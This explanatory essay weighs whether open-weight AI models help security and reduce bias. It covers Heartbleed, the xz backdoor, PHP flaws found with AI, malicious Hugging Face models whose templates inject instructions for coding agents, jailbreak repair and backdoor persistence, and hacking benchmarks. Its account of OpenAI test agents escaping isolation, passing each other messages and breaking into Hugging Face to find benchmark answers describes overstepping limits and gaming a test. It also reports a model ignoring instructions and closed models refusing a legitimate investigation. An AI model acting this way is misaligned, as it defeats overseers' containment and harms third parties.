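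Heartbleed shows how long a serious flaw can go unnoticed in public code. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web used but that had only one full-time developer. The code did not check the length of certain messages, so an attacker could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014, after researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it.

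In 2024, someone outside the project found a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor who used the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then hid the backdoor in two releases early that year. On some systems, it would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first compromised release and before most Linux users had received it.

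Freund needed to inspect the software to work out what was wrong, which supports openness. But he started looking because of a strange delay, and nobody had caught the backdoor by reading the code. Part of it was only in the packaged release, not in the public code that reviewers would normally look at.

### AI bug-finding and the PHP flaws

AI can greatly increase the number of reviewers, because a company can run many copies of a model on the same code. In 2026, researchers used AI this way on PHP, an open-source programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. On 21 October, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, with one of these flaws, a request that reached PHP's memory limit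 at a particular moment could cause PHP to leave unfinished data behind and later treat it as valid.

The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). An outside audit found one of them in 2024, but the developers did not fix it then. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) quotes the foundation's explanation. Every possible repair had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites, and the security team decided by consensus. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy. Work on a repair stopped and restarted for months.

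On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws. Calif had developed working attacks with the help of AI. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. The foundation said publicly that these reports made the full danger clear. The repair became its security staff's top priority but still took ten weeks.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. People had known about one of the flaws since 2024, so AI's main contribution there was to help show that an attacker could exploit it. That was valuable because the developers had put off the repair partly because they lacked such proof.

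AI can find flaws, but people who can judge and repair them are still scarce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. One of them has to read each report and try to reproduce the flaw before the team reaches a verdict. If AI leads to ten times as many reports, the team can easily become the new bottleneck. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for the language's security.

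The people involved also had trouble keeping the repair secret until everyone could install it. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, and the foundation accuses the security firm Chainguard of releasing repaired files early, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came about two days before the rumours Greig describes began to spread on social media, so someone may have found a flaw independently.

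Whittaker judges that defenders largely averted a wave of mass attacks. But Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched. One survey found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive fixes from the project. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October.

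Because PHP's code is open, several outside groups could examine it without asking permission, and their combined findings ended two years of delay. A company with closed-source software can now run the same kind of AI search on its own code, so it needs outside reviewers less than before. But if it ignores the flaws it finds, outsiders are less likely to notice.

### Flaws in the code and files around a model

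A downloaded model usually comes with more than its weights, which may include settings, a script that loads it, and a template that puts the user's words into the format the model expects. AI agents also need a "harness", the software that lets a model observe its surroundings and act. The Linux Foundation argues that this software largely determines how an agent behaves in practice. People can read and patch all of this as they would other software, and Zingg and colleagues agree that the many-reviewers argument applies to this code.

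In May 2026, attackers put a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open model, on Hugging Face. They copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training results while it downloaded and ran a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

The security company HiddenLayer found the fake on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but doesn't give the exact time the fake was online. The model reached first place on the site's trending list. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these figures. Of the 667 accounts that "liked" the model, 657 had names matching one of two patterns typical of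 automatically generated accounts. The download count doesn't show how many people ran the script.

HiddenLayer, a company with no connection to OpenAI or Hugging Face, noticed the malware and helped to get it removed quickly, which looks like a success for outside review. But it also found six other models with nearly identical malicious scripts, which a related account had uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. Some were named as if they were versions of well-known models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The script fetched its commands from another website, so the attackers could change what it did without touching the files on Hugging Face, and a reviewer who followed the link on the wrong day might have found nothing harmful.

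Estimates of how common such files are depend heavily on what people count. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, has examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. A suspicious file is not necessarily an attack, however. Malware researchers at malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories in November and reported only five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five were still online on 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

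Attackers had altered the template in those five models. When a user typed a common phrase, three of the models would output instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script. The cause was readable text in the template, which a reviewer could find and delete without retraining the model, though to a user it would look like a fault in the model's behaviour.

Hugging Face can also act quickly once someone alerts it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes another case that month, in which an AI agent published models containing programs that stole login details. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day that researchers at the security company JFrog say the first one appeared. JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Hugging Face had shown no warning for one of the models, which had no weights.

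Users can partly protect themselves by comparing a file's fingerprint with the one the real developer published, though Zingg and colleagues expect that many won't. Users can also refuse to run any script that comes with a model.

### Flaws in a model's behaviour

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. A researcher who finds one can show that it works, but she can't point to the faulty weights, and the developer can't fix the problem by changing a few lines. Freund, by contrast, could trace a half-second delay to the program that caused it and take the program apart.

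The developer's cheapest way to repair a reported jailbreak is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it refuses such requests. Zingg and colleagues warn that this is unreliable and sometimes only makes the flaw harder to find. The model may learn to refuse the wordings in the examples but still answer others. The reported jailbreak then fails when the developer retries it, so the repair looks complete. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent study, safety training left backdoors in place, which suggests that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have a flaw. Methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have similar problems.

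Zingg and colleagues think retraining from scratch is the only way to be certain of removing a particular vulnerability. Retraining a large model can cost tens of millions of dollars, so no developer will do it for every jailbreak. The new model may also have flaws of its own. A language model can give a harmful answer even if everything in its training data was harmless, because it produces text nobody has written before.

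If the developer produces a better model, it still has to reach the people using the old one. Phones and web browsers check for updates and often install them automatically, but downloaded models have no comparable system. Some run on machines with no internet connection. Others are derivatives, and a repair designed for the original may not work on them or may undo changes that their users need. Many people use open models through an app or a hosting company, which can switch all its customers to the repaired version, but each host has to decide to do so.

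Users' reasons to install a repair also depend on whom the flaw harms. A security hole in PHP is likely to hurt the website's owner, so she has good reason to patch it. Some flaws in models also hurt the user, and a business whose AI agent obeys instructions hidden on a web page will want an agent that ignores them. But a jailbreak mostly endangers other people. Someone who wants a model's help to make a weapon benefits from the flaw and will keep the old version. Even if he installed the new one, he could fine-tune the repair away.

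For this kind of flaw, a high adoption rate can be misleading. If 95% of users installed the repair, the other 5% would probably include almost everyone who wanted to exploit the flaw. The repair protects the public only if those people install it or can no longer find the old weights, and the developer cannot ensure either. For this reason, Zingg and colleagues conclude that finding jailbreaks in open models currently helps attackers more than defenders.

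Developers can do some of the repair work before release. Casper and colleagues recommend that a developer first offer limited access to a model, watch for unexpected uses and then decide whether to publish the weights. Z.AI did something similar when it gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. But a short trial with a few partners will miss flaws that only appear once many people use the model. According to the many-reviewers argument, those are the flaws the public should catch.

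### Repairing a closed model

A closed provider finds it just as hard to remove a flaw from the weights, but has much more control over which version people use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Casper and colleagues write that outsiders then found it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and users did not have to install anything.

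Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could take down its own copy, but it could not stop people from using and sharing copies that had already been downloaded. OpenAI has not tried to recall the model, so this side of the comparison is hypothetical.

A closed provider can also block a jailbreak without changing the model, by adding a filter on requests or answers. People running an open model could leave that filter off. By the D and A comparison, both kinds of developer may hear about a jailbreak equally early, but the closed provider can use that warning to protect the public much more easily.

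The same control lets a provider change its model without customers seeing the change, so they usually can't check whether a repair removed a flaw or introduced a new one. If the provider decides a flaw isn't worth repairing, customers can't repair it themselves.

Someone running an open model can compare a new version with the old one before switching, and go back if the new one is worse. A hospital that finds a dangerous error in how its model handles drug names could fine-tune its own copy that week, without persuading a company to prioritize the problem. The fine-tuning might be imperfect, but the hospital has a strong incentive to test it properly. Open weights therefore give the most control over repair to users who want the flaw fixed and have the skills to work on it.

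### Defences that came from research on open models

The best security evidence for openness comes from research that helped protect other models. Zingg and colleagues are sceptical of most security claims for open models, but they write that much of what people know about language models' vulnerabilities came from work on open-weight models, and that researchers applied this work to closed models too. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time.

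The attacks that carried over from open models to GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave closed developers early warning of a shared weakness that they might not have found by testing their own models separately. Keeping a model's weights secret was not enough to protect it, because attackers could use an open model's weights to develop attacks that also worked on closed models.

Research on open models can also help explain a weakness, which makes it easier to choose a defence. Models are easier to jailbreak in languages that are rare in their training data. Researchers who studied models' internal activity found that the mechanism behind refusals is largely the same across languages, but that models are worse at telling harmful from harmless requests in languages other than English. This suggests that a model may know a language well enough to answer a request but fail to recognise that it is harmful.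 Any developer can reduce the problem by adding safety examples in more languages, whether or not it publishes its weights.

Another defence is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, but it also removed many harmless documents. The method is especially useful for open models because it does not depend on a refusal that users can train away, though it can also protect closed models. It seems to work best for removing a whole technical field, and less well for general habits such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

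Researchers could have done some of this work through private access to closed models, but only if the companies chose them. The research also helps attackers, who can read the same papers and try the same prompts. Findings from old or small open models may not hold for the best current models.

Closed models may benefit most from these findings. Once researchers publish a weakness and a defence against it, a closed provider can add the defence to its service and protect all its customers at once. Developers of open models can build the defence into their next release, but copies of the models the researchers studied will remain in use without it.

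## Defenders and attackers using the same open models

The signatories of the July 2026 letter also argued that defenders need AI as capable as the AI attackers use. Developers of closed models sell such AI to defenders too, so by NTIA's rule the argument depends on whether defenders need a model they can run themselves. The best-documented case in which they needed one is a break-in at Hugging Face that month.

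### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, and meant to keep the agents on isolated computers with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around the isolation through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, which they also used to leave each other messages. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

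Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed on the public internet. By 12 July agents had gained high-level access to several groups of the company's servers. Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

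Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading closed models through commercial interfaces. But the logs were full of real attack commands, and the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

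The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. AI agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. In a later summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says open models, particularly GLM-5.2, also helped it decipher most of the intruder's encrypted commands.

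Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July and said it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models.

### What Hugging Face gained from running its own model

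Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for work that the closed models had refused. It also avoided sending the logs, which contained stolen credentials, to another company during the break-in. No provider could change the model or cut off access during the investigation, and AISI lists this kind of dependability among the benefits of open weights.

If Hugging Face had joined OpenAI's programme for vetted users before the attack, it might have avoided the refusals and might not have needed GLM-5.2 for the analysis. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, and they would also need to arrange a vetted account in advance. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

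However, vetted access would still have meant sending the logs to the provider. It also helps only the people a provider approves, which may exclude small firms, volunteer programmers and organisations in some countries. Open weights require no such approval, but a model as large as GLM-5.2 needs data-centre hardware, which Hugging Face could get more easily than a small business. A business can avoid buying the hardware by renting the model from a hosting company, but it then has to send its logs to that company.

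The incident is weaker evidence about how well GLM-5.2 did the work. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate and does not compare GLM-5.2 with another model on the same logs. Having a model read an intruder's logs is also risky, because the intruder may have written instructions there to mislead it. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. But the model was hijacked sooner than closed American models when CAISI tailored the attacks to it.

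A closed developer's software carried out the break-in, so the incident isn't evidence of how attackers use open models either. It shows that a company can keep a model's weights private and still fail to contain the model during testing. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in how people interpret the break-in, because its business depends on open models.

Closed models have helped defenders on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) states that participants used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of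 them serious or critical. The totals are hard to compare because the two efforts differed in length and in who took part. But defenders can find flaws with closed or open models, so the strongest argument for open weights is that they can be used with confidential data and by people whom closed providers will not vet.

### How well open models can attack

In July 2026, AISI measured what an attacker gains from an open model by giving GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. The result at the expert level is less certain because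 only eight of the 70 tasks were that hard.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own. The test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading model at hacking even when it was new.

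AISI estimated that open models lag four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate may not hold for the newest closed models. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and the open models it tested matched closed models from before those jumps. The simulated networks in the test also had nobody defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company.

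The open models are more useful to attackers than the lag suggests because they are cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for every one with Opus 4.5. The open models were also much cheaper on the long attack.

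Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even with the best of 30 published jailbreaks. But it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known flaw. Those tasks did not mention a criminal purpose, which a sensible attacker would also leave out.

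CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is consistent with AISI's result on short tasks. The table gives its scores on two benchmarks. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome web browser into the most powerful attacks it can. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
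| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the closed models without their usual filters, so attackers may not be able to use all the ability it measured in GPT-5.5. They can use GLM-5.2's full ability by running it on their own machines. The gap in ability between open and closed models therefore overstates the gap in what attackers can use.

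### Removing safeguards and the permanence of release

A small amount of further training is often enough to remove an open model's refusals, as Tse and colleagues write, and it also often defeats methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Altering the largest models takes more computing power and expertise, but one capable group can do it once and publish the result for everyone else to download.

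Some people weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, so a company that adapts one for customer service may also make it easier to misuse. Others remove refusals for a good reason. For example, a security team investigating a break-in might want a model that won't refuse to work on material that looks dangerous.

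Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but none yet reliably withstands a determined attacker. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test a version of each model with its safeguards removed before releasing the model. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, testing only the intact version becomes more misleading as models grow.

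If those tests miss a danger, the developer can't recall the model after release and can only warn people and help them prepare. The tests also can't cover methods nobody has invented yet, and a better way of running agents could make an old model more dangerous. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one, although waiting also hurts defenders who need the model now.

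### Marginal risk

The fact that criminals could use an open model doesn't show how much harm its release would cause. They might do the same damage with another tool. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospital computer systems. With existing tools 50 succeed, and with a new open model 60 would. The model's marginal risk is the ten extra break-ins a year, not all 60. If hospitals also used the model to find and repair weaknesses, and this stopped 15 of the 60, there would be 45 break-ins. That is five fewer than before the release, so the release would have reduced harm.

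Kapoor and colleagues estimate marginal risk by choosing a specific threat and asking how much of it already exists and how well current defences cope. They then look for evidence of what open models add to the threat and how easily people could defend against it. When they applied this approach to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not done enough to establish the marginal risk. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with other available tools.

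The AISI and CAISI tests compare models with one another, so they only partly show how much risk a new open model adds. Estimating that marginal risk would require comparing attackers who have the model with similar attackers who do not. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, but this doesn't show whether the attack would have failed without them.

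Comparing each new open model only with those already released can also hide a growing risk. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release has a small marginal risk, but ten releases together may have a large one. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as each model. Otherwise, each company can cite the previous company's release as evidence that its own adds nothing new.

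How much a new open model helps each side depends on what that side could already use. Well-connected defenders may already have vetted access to a closed model that is better than any open one, so a new open model helps them mainly with confidential work. Attackers can't get that access legitimately, so they gain more from the open model. The balance is better for defenders without vetted access, who get a new tool at the same time as attackers. A release is therefore more likely to reduce harm where many defenders lack good tools and can quickly fix the vulnerabilities they find.

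### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

The filtering experiment on biological threats described earlier comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They removed text about such threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Then, to simulate an attack, they fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of that kind of text.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by earlier methods. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt or that it found with a search tool. The method therefore offers most protection when the information is hard to find elsewhere. The models were also small by current standards, and a well-funded attacker could afford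 much more training.

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because much of the necessary knowledge is ordinary programming. A model that understands why a piece of code is unsafe can help someone repair it or exploit it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried a partial approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the share of the improvement that remained was

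(81 − 33) / (90.5 − 33) = 48 / 57.5 ≈ 83%

The filtering removed about a sixth of the hacking ability the new model would have gained over its predecessor. Unlike a filter on a company's servers, this reduction stays with the weights when people download them. But the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, and the score doesn't measure how easily an attacker could restore the lost ability through fine-tuning.

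### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench.

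Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to make repairs that still protect people after the weights are public, though it doesn't make the model itself safer. Two weeks is very little time for this, since PHP's developers took ten weeks that autumn to fix flaws they already knew about. The delay was more useful for the private testing it allowed.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, which wrote the risk framework with Z.ai, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had done so before. According to the article, Z.ai added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. None of these protections binds people who run the downloaded model, and Z.ai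 acknowledged that it would not be able to control how they modified or used it.

Fasano and colleagues examined GLM-5.3 a month after the planned release of its weights. They found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete working attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. They concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. They also cited CAISI's September assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

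Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to draw attention to the difference in safeguards. The comparison is a fair description of what attackers face when they use each model as its developer intended. But the bypass rate makes little difference to the overall risk from open weights, because a skilled attacker could have removed the refusals even if GLM-5.3 had refused every request in Anthropic's tests. The risk depends more on how much the model can do without refusals, compared with older open models and the other tools attackers already had.

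Z.ai had argued for release in August, writing that a world with open "attack surfaces" must also have "an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, which would help volunteers who might not get vetted access to a closed model. Z.ai could run those scans on its own servers, so the offer doesn't depend on open weights. The Hugging Face case supports Z.ai's argument better, because that team had to keep its data in-house.

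In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published before Anthropic's report, responded that early tests of other open models suggested the alarm might be excessive. In July American and British testers had found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, without their safeguards, did so on 20 tasks on average. This is good evidence about Kimi K3 but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is newer and was trained specifically for this kind of work.

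Later measurements put GLM-5.3 behind the best closed models but ahead of earlier open ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so comparing their figures can't show whether the gap has changed since July.

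In October the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions. That could be a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because a security team has to give the model access to its own network and rely on it to touch only what it was asked to.

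## Whether more varied contributors and data reduce bias

Some supporters of open models expect openness to make AI less biased by bringing in more varied contributors and data. This requires that a more varied group of people join, that they can change what a model learns, and that their changes reduce bias.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a separate argument about variety across models rather than bias within one. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and says a society will then need many different assistants for the same reason it needs a free and varied press. Someone who can buy both a socialist and a conservative newspaper is better informed than someone who can buy only one, even though both are slanted. LeCun could therefore be right even if openness never made any single model less biased, but his argument fails if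 all the models lean the same way.

### Who takes part

The best data on participation come from Hugging Face. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. For most comparisons they counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

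Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads, but their share then fell steeply. The share for all companies fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share for individuals with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. The combined share for universities and non-profits stayed at about 14–15%.

These figures don't mean that far more people now shape what language models learn. Much of the growth began with the image generator Stable Diffusion, for which hobbyists made add-ons that imitate particular artistic styles. More recently, over 22% of downloads went to three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into formats that are easier to run, which adds nothing to what the models have learned.

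Repackaging doesn't explain the whole change. Even when Longpre and colleagues credited each derivative's downloads to the maker of the original model, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Concentration then started to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads.

Download data also contain little information about who the contributors are. An account with no listed employer could belong to a student in Lagos or an engineer in California. Anyone who wants to make a model's original data more varied also needs to know what is in it. Finding this out has become harder even as the number of contributors has grown, because models with publicly available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 39% in 2025.

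### BLOOM, Aya and Apertus

A few projects deliberately recruited a wide range of contributors. The best known is BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion weights, built by a research collaboration called BigScience. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered for BigScience and hundreds of them contributed directly. They came from 38 countries, though more came from the US than from any other, and they included linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists. They assembled 498 datasets in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

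On HELM, a large set of English-language tests from Stanford, BLOOM was one of the best models for fairness, average for bias, and slightly more toxic than average. Fairness in HELM mostly means that a model stays accurate when the wording changes to another dialect or mentions another group, while bias covers stereotypes in the text it writes. The wide recruitment may have helped with fairness, but we can't tell from this comparison because the other models differed from BLOOM in size, data and training method. BLOOM's extra languages were also least likely to help on tests in English.

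A list of languages can make a dataset sound more varied than it is. Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM translated very poorly between Swahili and Yoruba, which were on its list of training languages but had fewer than 50,000 tokens each. It translated well from Galician, which was not on the list but closely resembles Portuguese. Speakers of a small language may therefore gain little from a project that lists their language but includes very little text in it.

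For its Aya project, the research lab of the AI company Cohere recruited about 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries, many of whom wrote or corrected training examples in their own languages. *Aya Model* (2024) reports tests of toxicity and bias in 18 languages, more than any earlier analysis known to the researchers. When completing sentences in 14 languages, the Aya model produced toxic text less often than a baseline model, mT0x, and its worst answers were less toxic on average.

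This is encouraging, but the volunteers' contributions may not explain it, because Aya was also trained on machine-translated text and older datasets. Low toxicity also doesn't imply low bias, since a model could avoid toxic language and still recommend men for better jobs.

Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, goes further in both variety and openness. According to *Apertus* (2025), the model's training text covers more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. Because the model is fully open, researchers can count how much text each language contributed. They could also train two small models with the same code, one on the full mixture and one on a narrower mixture of the same size, and compare their biases, which they couldn't do with the weights alone. That would test the diversity argument much better than comparing BLOOM with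 unrelated models.

### Public input into a closed model

The best-controlled experiment on varied input took place at a closed developer. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues at Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. The sample reflected the population's age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers could not balance it by race, and they excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

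Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be accepted. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, it scored 0.72 and narrowly missed. If 95% of one group but only half of the other agreed, it scored 0.475. This rule stops a large group from imposing its views on a small one, but it also removes requests that matter greatly to one group but that the other rejects. The participants therefore influenced the model mainly through what they already agreed on.

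The researchers turned the accepted statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between a model's possible answers during training. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. The public version was less biased on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. The improvement was comparatively large on disability. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and maths (85.6% and 85.2%).

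Since only the constitution differed, this is good evidence that its content reduced the measured bias, but much weaker evidence that the variety of its contributors did. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, and the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. A single employee could have written its principle of choosing the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to collect several constitutions from varied groups and several from narrow ones, then train a model on each.

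The public model was also no better at reflecting Americans' political opinions. Its answers to survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to answer more often.

Anthropic did all this without releasing any weights. NTIA counts only the benefits that open weights add, so by that standard the lower bias is not a benefit of openness. The developer of a closed model decides whether to consult the public and what to do with the answers. Open weights would let a city council or a patients' group run a similar process without asking a company first.

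### More web data and later training

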